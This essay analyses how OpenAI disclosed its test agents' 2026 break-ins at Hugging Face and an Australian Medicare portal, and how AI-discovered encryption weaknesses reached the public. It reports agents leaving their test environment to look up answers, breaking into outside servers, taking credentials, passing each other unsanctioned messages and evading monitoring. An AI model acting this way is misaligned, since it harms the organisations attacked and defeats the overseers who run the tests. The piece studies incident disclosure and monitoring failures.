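Anthropic knew what Claude Mythos Preview could do before it warned anyone, but OpenAI did not notice when its AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026. In July they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Hugging Face published an account of the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that they were its own. In June, another OpenAI agent had broken into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September.

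The attack on Hugging Face did far more damage than the Medicare incident, yet Hugging Face thanked OpenAI for its help, while Australia's prime minister publicly rebuked the company. The longer delay in the Medicare case may not fully explain the different reactions, because OpenAI did not know about the incident for much of that time and Australian officials had other reasons to be angry.

| Step (all dates in 2026) | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
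|---|---|---|
| Break-in | July 11–13 | June 18 |
| OpenAI learns of it | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI tells the victim | July 20 | September 10 |
| Police or security services hear of it | By July 16, from Hugging Face | September 15, from the agency that runs the portal |
| First public account | July 16, by Hugging Face | September 24, by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese |
| OpenAI acknowledges it publicly | July 21 | September 24 |

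### How OpenAI found out about Hugging Face

During a test of their hacking skills, the agents left their test environment and looked for the answers on the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might have them. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On July 16, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that AI agents had carried out the entire attack, but the company did not know which model powered them. The public therefore knew about the attack and the use of AI agents before anyone had identified whose agents they were. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agents were so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize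 its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

OpenAI first responded to the announcement as a worried customer, asking Hugging Face on July 17 whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, and investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved. On July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI learned from this reply that it was responsible for the attack.

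Parts of OpenAI had known for weeks that something was wrong. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another where they were not supposed to and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. Investigators found that somebody had taken control of the service. It was repaired, and the tests were allowed to resume on July 7, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July failure did not know about the messages colleagues had seen in May or understand their significance.

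OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. People familiar with its testing told Reuters, in a story reprinted by CTech, that the company often runs several tests at once, which produce too much data for employees to watch every system in real time. But Delangue told Fortune (2026) that analysing the agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI has since put much more computing power into automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning, which suggests that it could have monitored them more closely before.

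### How Australia found out about Medicare

OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it broke into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It copied internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and left files of its own behind, according to a later OpenAI statement quoted in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

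Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare break-in. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack prompted the company to search billions of earlier training and test runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

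The documents show that the Australian government was slow too. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am on September 10 in Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and started work on the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI had offered to brief the agency's security teams. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), Services Australia first contacted the company for details on September 22. Albanese made the breach public two days later, Australian time, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready.

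### Ignorance and concealment

The usual count is that OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the break-in. That count uses an American date for the break-in and an Australian date for the email reporting it. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days. The total includes both the time before OpenAI knew about the break-in and the time when it knew but had not yet told Australia.

| Period | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
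|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not know | 9 days | Up to 55 days |
| OpenAI knows but has not told the victim | Less than a day | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI has told the victim but the public does not know OpenAI's role | 1 day | 14 days |

OpenAI did not know it had anything to report until 55 of the 84 days had passed. Albanese said it took the company "way too long to inform the government". His criticism is fair for the last 29 days, but for the first 55 the complaint should be that OpenAI did not know what its own agents were doing.

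The Cold War theories of secrecy do not cover those 55 days, because a company that does not know what its agents have done has not decided to keep it secret. Stalin knew he had sent pilots to Korea and Eisenhower knew he had approved the U-2 flights, so historians can treat their silence as a decision and look for the reasons. As in Korea, only internal records can show why an actor stayed silent, and the date OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in still comes from the company's own account of its review.

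A company can still be at fault for not knowing about an incident, because it decides how closely to watch its agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and flagged it for urgent staff review. If so, better monitoring in June could have eliminated most of the 55 days. A disclosure deadline that runs only from the date a company discovers an incident would therefore give it a reason to look less carefully. Punishing companies for whatever they find in their old records could also discourage them from looking. OpenAI learned about the Medicare incident by choosing to search, and would have had nothing to disclose if it hadn't.

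The 29-day delay is harder to excuse. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. OpenAI accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. But the email it sent after four weeks of investigation was not a full account, at only five paragraphs, and it contained a serious mistake. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement later that month lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

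A company that knows about a break-in and has not told the victim may be preparing to do so, or it may be hoping that nobody will find out. There is some evidence for the second explanation in OpenAI's case. OpenAI published preliminary findings about the Hugging Face attack one day after learning of its own role, so it could move quickly. By then Hugging Face had announced the attack and contacted the FBI, and the address of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation, so OpenAI's role would probably have come out soon anyway. OpenAI faced no such pressure over the Medicare breach in Australia. When it published its full report on Hugging Face on August 26, it had known about the Medicare breach for two weeks and had told neither the victim nor the public. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met Altman in September and says that Altman did not mention the breach, though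 Altman may not have known about it.

However, OpenAI did report a break-in that its victim had missed for twelve weeks, and it offered supporting evidence. It could probably have said nothing without being found out, so the delay looks more like a failure to treat the matter as urgent than an attempt to hide the break-in. The timing of OpenAI's notices to other Australian agencies supports this reading. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company found activity at four of them in mid-August. It told Services Australia and Victoria's health department on September 10, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales on September 18, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on September 24.

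OpenAI could cite new information to excuse its delay in disclosure before August 12, but not after. Eisenhower could not use that excuse for the U-2 cover story.

### What earlier notice would have changed

Before July 11, OpenAI could have helped Hugging Face most by stopping the tests. Once the attack had begun, it could have told Hugging Face who was responsible and what the agents had taken, and shut them down at the source. Without this help, Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried to analyse them with leading commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked its requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. It also replaced credentials beyond those it knew were affected and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

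It is uncertain how much of this work OpenAI could have saved Hugging Face, which would still have had to check its own systems rather than rely entirely on the attacker's account. But nine days is a long time to search for an intruder when its owner, OpenAI, had detailed logs.

Earlier recognition would also have helped OpenAI. On July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, the agents read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. If OpenAI had checked its agents right after the announcement, it might have stopped them before they read those secrets.

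The Medicare agent had finished long before anyone knew about it, but anyone else who found the flaw it used could still have exploited it. If OpenAI had written on August 12, Services Australia could have closed the portal about four weeks earlier, replaced the stolen credentials, and searched its records for other intruders. If there was a 2% chance each week that somebody else would find the flaw (an invented number), the chance over 29 days would be about 8% (1 − 0.98^(29/7)). There is no evidence that anyone did, and the chance would be lower for a flaw that only a very capable model could find.

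The mistake about credentials may have mattered as much as the delay, because an agency that believed the email would have had no particular reason to replace the credentials. The choice of inbox also added to the delay. A phone call to the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that handles cyber defence, would have avoided the day-and-a-half wait for somebody to read the email, and perhaps most of the nine days before the prime minister's office heard.

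At Victoria's health department, the agents had found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this information the department meant to make available. Either way, the department could have decided in August whether the key was a problem.

### How far the delay caused the consequences

OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of linking its agents to the attack, but prompt disclosure did not protect it from serious consequences, including legal trouble. Other AI executives demanded more detail, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the incident two days after the announcement, according to Fortune (2026). In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).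 Prompt disclosure may have preserved OpenAI's relationship with Hugging Face. OpenAI's announcement quoted Delangue as saying that Hugging Face was grateful for the collaboration.

The direct harm in Australia was small. Marles said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public, according to the Associated Press story *'Expressed my disappointment'* (Fortune, 2026). He still called the situation "fundamentally unacceptable". The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review, and opened an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian security agencies had missed the break-in.

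We can separate the effects of the breach from those of the delay by asking what would have happened if OpenAI had phoned on August 12 with what it knew. The answers below are judgements based on officials' complaints.

| Consequence | If OpenAI had phoned on August 12 |
|---|---|
| Inquiry into possible criminal charges | Likely anyway, because it concerns the unauthorised access |
| Questions about why Australian agencies missed the break-in | Likely anyway |
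| Albanese's rebuke | Milder, because he objected to the timing and the generic inbox as well as the breach |
| OpenAI's apology | Likely, but shorter |
| OpenAI's promises to improve how it reports incidents | Less likely |

Marles's main concern would have been the same if Australia had heard about the incident the next morning. He compared the portal to something behind a low fence, and said the worrying part was that the agent had climbed over although nobody had asked it to.

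The apology shows the effect of the delay most clearly. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on September 28, OpenAI apologised for the access and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated both points to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. OpenAI also promised a taskforce of outside local experts to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year. It promised Australian governments and businesses credits from a $1 billion cyber defence fund as well. The reporting rules address the delay, but the fund is for improving security in general, and OpenAI might have offered it after any embarrassing breach.

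A long delay on its own seems to cause little anger. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare waited longest of the four agencies, but OpenAI's agents appear to have downloaded only public material there. Ministers concentrated on Medicare, where the delay made a real intrusion into a trusted institution look worse.

### Other reasons for Australia's reaction

A government has more ways to express its anger than a company does. Australia could open a criminal inquiry, summon executives and propose new laws. Hugging Face works with AI laboratories, and OpenAI gave it access to a programme that provides security teams with more capable models, so it had commercial reasons to stay on good terms. Hugging Face may therefore have been less satisfied than its thanks suggested, especially since Delangue was also asking OpenAI to release the agents' logs with sensitive details removed.

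Australia also heard about the Medicare break-in after the world knew about Hugging Face. The break-in had happened first, so OpenAI could not yet have learned from July when its agent entered the portal. In August, however, it ignored that lesson by calling the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" while still keeping quiet about Medicare. If Albanese had announced the break-in before anyone had heard of Hugging Face, it might have seemed like an odd accident. The Hugging Face attack made it look like part of a pattern and showed Australians how quickly OpenAI could disclose an incident.

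Domestic politics gave the government reasons to be both harsh and lenient. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) cites an August survey in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes local opposition to data centres and to changes in copyright law. Criticising an American AI company was unlikely to lose votes, and the incident strengthened the government's case for the AI safety legislation it wants to introduce in 2027. But the government also hopes AI companies will invest in Australia, which may explain why Marles played down the harm while condemning the breach.

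Two cases cannot separate these explanations, because the case with the slow disclosure also had the government victim and was announced second. A more useful comparison would be a similar break-in that a laboratory disclosed to the affected government within a day. OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to get into the US Department of Education's website that summer, so the American government had less to complain about. The Australian government's own conduct counts against the delay as a full explanation. Ministers complained about OpenAI's 29 days, but their own agency took 12 days to reply to an email about a break-in, which would have been hard to defend if speed had been the government's only concern.

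### Disclosures after July

More cases came out once outsiders knew about the attack on Hugging Face. On July 28, the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, said the agents had also broken into one of its customers' systems (Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026)). The same day, OpenAI updated its original statement to say that the agents had used four accounts on four services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it was telling the services' owners directly. In mid-September, after emailing Services Australia but before Albanese's announcement, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation.

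Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI was now searching its agents' activity as far back as November 2025. By October 10, the company had notified Australia about a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Some of these later cases may reflect how hard OpenAI was looking more than how often its agents misbehaved.

OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their models. Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, which it did not name. At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had not faced that situation in Australia, so his statement is weak evidence that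 it would have disclosed a breach sooner than OpenAI did.

Kwon said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and supported mandatory reporting of breaches. Some early reports will be wrong. If a search of a billion runs wrongly flagged only one in 10 million, it would produce 100 false alarms, each of which could send a small agency looking for a nonexistent intruder. But the Medicare email contained errors despite the delay, and an early notice that clearly marks what is still uncertain would let the victim start checking.

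Mandatory reporting would also need a threshold. OpenAI did not think the activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare met its own criterion for disclosure, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". But the agents had also tried and failed to get around the institute's access controls, and the institute might reasonably have wanted to know about those attempts in August.

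## The 2026 encryption weaknesses: private reports, then a public warning

OpenAI told Hugging Face and the Australian government about its agents' break-ins after they happened. OpenAI and Anthropic had a chance to warn earlier when their unreleased models found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. As far as outsiders know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses. The companies told the US government privately. The public heard on December 2, 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged owners of the government's most sensitive systems to replace their encryption faster. Neither the agency nor the companies would say which encryption was weak, but within hours an outside expert published a plausible answer.

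### The confidential channel

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created a formal way for laboratories to show the US government their models in private. Agencies can test a powerful model for up to 30 days before its developer plans to release it to other trusted partners, and can use this early access to strengthen networks and infrastructure. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) help run a classified benchmarking process that determines which models are good enough at hacking to qualify. Developers take part voluntarily, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, which broadly supports the order.

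The government also keeps the results private. Miller (2026), in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, reported that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. CAISI is the federal body that tests models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons. Miller wrote for an investors' website and named no source for the instruction, so the evidence is thin. But it is consistent with a later report. In August the news site Semafor reported that the White House did not plan to publish the details of a testing framework it had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic.

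A columnist at Semafor defended the secrecy, arguing that testing gives the government a head start on new hacking tools and defences, which it would want to keep private anyway. Publishing the results, the columnist added, could also show thieves which model is most worth stealing. AI safety advocates objected that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, and that outsiders cannot judge tests they have never seen. The columnist replied that the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, so there is little to hide yet. But outside criticism is most useful when tests are new. The case for secrecy is stronger for a particular model's results than for the test methods.

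The private scheme may also be less voluntary than it looks. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, December 6) that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If this is right, the public cannot find out which models the government stopped or whether it had good reasons.

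The order has a gap, because its 30-day tests apply only to models a company plans to release. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. A company that never releases anything, such as Safe Superintelligence, might never have to show the government a model. The export controls that led Anthropic to switch off its two best models in June had the same gap. They covered only those two models, and some reports suggest a successor finished training later that month without facing any controls.

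The institute proposes three ways to close the gap. Officials could read the order's phrase "under development" as covering access to internal models. The president could require companies to hand over such models for testing. Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their best internal models can do. In each case, the duty would begin as soon as a model matched or beat the company's best scores on the classified benchmarks, whatever its stage of development.

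Under such a rule, the government would learn about strong models, but not necessarily about what they have found. A model might discover a new attack on encryption months after its developer had reported its benchmark scores. In the encryption case, the companies reported the discovery itself, even though the models were unreleased. Ding found that a confidential channel can spare laboratories from provoking their rivals, which may help explain why the companies were willing to report it.

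### Other disclosure rules

Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee, Jam Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed a broader system in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). A developer, outside tester or government agency that found evidence of a dangerous capability in an AI model would report it to a central coordinator. The coordinator would pass the important reports to people who could analyse the danger and respond, giving them as much time as possible. This resembles how security researchers report software flaws to the people who can fix them.

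The encryption case roughly followed this plan, with the laboratories as finders and the NSA as coordinator. But the NSA is an awkward choice because it also spies on foreign communications and may want to exploit a weakness before anyone repairs it. The case also lacked a disclosure deadline like the usual 90 days for software flaws. The institute's account of Executive Order 14409 mentions no deadline for telling the public.

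California and the European Union rely more on legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so the law covers models that a company never releases. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm.

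Neither law fits the encryption weaknesses well. Both define incidents mainly by the harm an AI system has caused or by a failure to control it. A model that finds a weakness in widely used mathematics has done what its developer asked and may not have hurt anyone. California's summaries might cover such a finding if the developer thought it could lead to a catastrophe, but they go to state officials, not the public. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they are put on the market. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore probably had no clear legal duty to tell anybody.

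### From the summer to December 2

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over the internet. It also produces digital signatures, which show that a website or software update is genuine. Most of it uses either RSA, which would fail if someone could quickly factor very large numbers, or elliptic curves, which would fail if someone could quickly solve the discrete logarithm problem. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST, the US standards agency, has been publishing replacements called post-quantum standards since 2024. The main ones are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

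According to VandeHei, in the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. The companies had not cracked it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work. It feared, among other things, that China would steal what they had done and build on it.

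VandeHei could not tell whether all the companies complied. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that they did, in a story The Jerusalem Post reprinted as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had almost stopped in November.

News of OpenAI's pause came out on November 30. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026), a blogger's timeline of the week, quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Rumours were already spreading that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a computer science problem with implications for encryption.

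On the same day, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports that independent cryptographers considered the attack harmless in practice, because it needs far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. The attack was unrelated to the weaknesses the companies had reported privately, but the announcement meant that the first AI attack many people heard about that week was on the standards the government was about to recommend.

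On December 2 the NSA (2026) advised owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It revealed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office wrote that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's call. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

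Both government statements can be true, even though they sound contradictory, because a threat that is years away still calls for immediate action if the remedy also takes years. The NSA pointed out that some devices store their cryptography in hardware that nobody can update, so an agency that buys the wrong equipment today may have to replace it later. The statements also had different readers. Matishak and Martin (2026) explain in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance was mainly for classified and military networks and their contractors, while the joint statement addressed the whole country.

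### The rest of the week

The warning alarmed investors. Bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, had reached a two-year low by December 3, according to Constantin (2026) in *Prince*. Shares in cybersecurity companies soared. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

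That day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cleared up confusion between the discovery and the result Anthropic had published on Monday. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery was new and valid, and "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's result. Whitehouse had learned about it from the Americans through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery, he referred questions to the NSA.

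On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI acknowledged in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The Financial Times had reported this two days earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They also promised to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, rather than in several years.

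The White House shared the statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who praised cooperation between the companies and the government. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the coordinated release as an attempt to avoid repeating the previous days' confusion. They took their title from a US official who, three days into the government's public warnings, also had to explain to them that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people did not need to hoard food.

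### Why the secret could not last

A company can repair a flaw in its own software without telling anyone why. But a mathematical weakness in an elliptic curve can't be repaired, so millions of owners of websites, phones, bank terminals and satellites that depend on the curve have to replace it. The government could brief eight technology companies in private but not every hospital and small business, so it had to publicly ask them to replace their encryption. People who received such an unusually urgent request would want to know what had changed.

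Officials might have hidden the discovery for a while by citing only the threat from quantum computers, much as sanctions can cover for a covert operation in Joseph and Malis's model. Governments had been telling organisations for years to prepare for quantum computers, and in June Trump had signed another order, Executive Order 14412, to speed up the transition. But organisations had already heard that argument and were working towards deadlines around 2030, so the government needed a new one to persuade them to move much faster.

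The NSA's instructions for dealing with the weakness also gave clues about what it was. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the programming language Go, analyzed them the day they came out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). The agency told operators to look for several kinds of encryption, including almost all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. The list therefore included P-256 and Curve25519, which secure much of the web. But the agency accepted P-384 and RSA as a stopgap for parts of a system that could not move to the new standards at once. Valsorda concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Since the news came from AI companies, and nobody had announced a big advance in quantum computers, the attack probably worked on ordinary computers.

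Nadim Kobeissi, another cryptographer, objected that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade ago, so its absence proved little. This is a good objection. If the NSA would have left the 256-bit curves off its list whether or not they were the problem, an observer who thought there was a 30% chance that they were should keep the same estimate after seeing the list.

Better evidence arrived the next day. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 "was broken", adding that cryptographers use the word differently from other people. Google's Chrome team announced that from March 15, 2027, its browser would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites. Suppose Google had a 60% chance of announcing this if the 256-bit curves were the problem and a 5% chance otherwise. Both numbers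 are invented. The observer's 30% would then rise to

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 84%.

Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, noted by December 5 that the rumours had gone from vague to specific within days.

The NSA could have better hidden which methods were weak by telling everyone to stop using RSA and every elliptic curve at once. Chen's similarly broad instruction at OpenAI covered factoring, discrete logarithms, lattices and Boolean satisfiability, so readers learned that OpenAI was worried about cryptography but not which part. But operators who cannot yet install the new standards need to know what to use in the meantime. When the NSA recommended some of the old methods as a stopgap, it suggested that the others were worse.

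The secret would probably have come out anyway because so many people were involved, including researchers at three laboratories, staff at the companies that received briefings, and officials in at least two countries. The Information learned of OpenAI's pause before the NSA had published anything.

### What the government and the companies held back

By December 7 the public knew that the weaknesses existed and what to do about them, but not much else.

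| Information | What outsiders knew | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Official since December 2 | System owners, and rivals deciding where to look |
| Remedy | Official: post-quantum standards, with RSA or a larger curve as a stopgap | System owners |
| Discoverers | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own account | Rivals judging how far ahead the companies are |
| Affected algorithms | No official answer, but P-256 was the leading guess | Owners setting priorities, and attackers |
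| Method | Nothing | Attackers, and cryptographers checking related systems |
| Cost of an attack | Only that there was no immediate threat | Owners deciding how fast to move |
| Dates of discovery | "Recent months" | Critics judging the delay, and rivals |

The attack method deserves the most protection, because publishing it before people had replaced the weak encryption would help attackers immediately, while most system owners can upgrade without understanding it. But keeping it secret also prevents cryptographers from checking whether it works on related systems. int08h lists several that may depend on the same mathematics and asks what an attacker would need besides a public key. An attack that also needs a huge number of signatures from one device would be much less dangerous than one that needs only the public key.

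Withholding the names of the algorithms protected much less. Attackers can read Valsorda's post as easily as defenders can, and a foreign intelligence service probably has cryptographers who could have worked out the names themselves. Administrators of small systems, who don't read specialist blogs, are the most likely to miss such clues, so the official silence may have kept the names from them more effectively than from an adversary.

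System owners may most need to know how much computation an attack takes. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps, which cryptographers call 128 bits of security. A hypothetical machine that performed 10^18 steps per second would need about 11 trillion years. If a new attack took 2^100 steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same machine would still need around 40,000 years. At 2^80 steps, it would need two weeks. The official statements suggest that the attack still takes substantial computation, but they leave open whether the curve is safe for decades or a rich government could attack it next year. If officials published even a rough range for the number of steps, owners could judge how much to spend without learning how the attack works, but rivals could also judge how much they might gain by looking for it.

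The companies refused to publish exact discovery dates. Dates would help rivals estimate how quickly the companies' models were improving. They would also let the public work out how long the companies and the government had waited, as it could in the Medicare case. If VandeHei is right that the talks began in the summer, at least ten weeks passed before the public warning, but the first conversations may have been about general progress rather than a specific weakness.

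There is some evidence that the government used the time well. On December 2 it had detailed guidance ready and the support of eight companies that run much of the internet. VandeHei also reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected, so the agency does not seem to have caused any delay.

### Contradictory advice

Outsiders had to guess at what had not been disclosed, and they disagreed. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that the company had received a briefing and could not give all the details. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Valsorda thought RSA might be fine for now. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, argued that the warning set a strategic priority and did not describe an emergency, and that people were reading too much into it.

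An administrator who has a P-256 certificate and can't yet get a post-quantum one would get different advice from Valsorda, Prince and Joyce. Valsorda would advise switching to RSA or P-384 in the meantime. Someone who followed Prince might see no point in switching, and someone who followed Joyce might wait for the normal upgrade. If Valsorda is right, the switch is a useful and easy interim step, and official silence about the algorithms made administrators less likely to take it.

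*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) makes the fullest case against the government's handling of the disclosure. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, complains that NIST, which sets civilian standards, published only one short statement, late on December 3. The statement named no algorithms, and when it expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards, it seemed to be referring to Anthropic's published lattice research rather than the secret findings. As Soghoian understood it, academic cryptographers who knew more were sworn to secrecy. The best technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

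Soghoian worries most that panic will make organisations rush to replace their encryption. A hurried replacement costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down, as badly managed network changes have done before. Correcting dates in computers around the world for the year 2000 took years of planning and testing, and organisations that replace their encryption in a few months will not have that time.

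The confusion also risked making people distrust the remedy. Those who heard on Monday that AI had found an attack on post-quantum standards could reasonably have hesitated when they were told on Wednesday to adopt those standards immediately. Valsorda saw Monday's news as a reason for confidence in the new standards, because the laboratories had been attacking them and had found nothing better than a theoretical result. Anthropic and OpenAI addressed the confusion directly in their joint statement, but not until Saturday.

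Officials could have avoided some of this confusion without revealing the attack. They could have explained on December 2 that the finding had nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice research, as Whitehouse did a day later, and had NIST repeat the NSA's list of acceptable stopgaps for ordinary businesses. But some confusion was unavoidable, because any announcement that something is wrong with the internet's encryption, and that the details are secret, will attract speculation.

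### Rediscovery and stored messages

Withholding the details protects people only until someone else finds the same weaknesses. Two American companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, and a third was making progress in the same area. The companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". The public warning may also have helped rivals, who now know that AI can find such a weakness and, if the rumours are right, roughly where to look. Wiener would have considered that knowledge a large part of the solution.

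A calculation with invented numbers shows why an early warning can still be the safer choice. Suppose a hostile group has a 3% chance each month of finding a usable attack, and a public warning doubles this to 6%. System owners cannot start replacing their encryption until the warning, and then need seven months to finish. If the government warns them immediately, the chance that the group finds an attack before they finish is 1 − 0.94^7, or about 35%. If the government keeps quiet for a year before giving the warning, the chance is 1 − 0.97^12 × 0.94^7, or about 55%.

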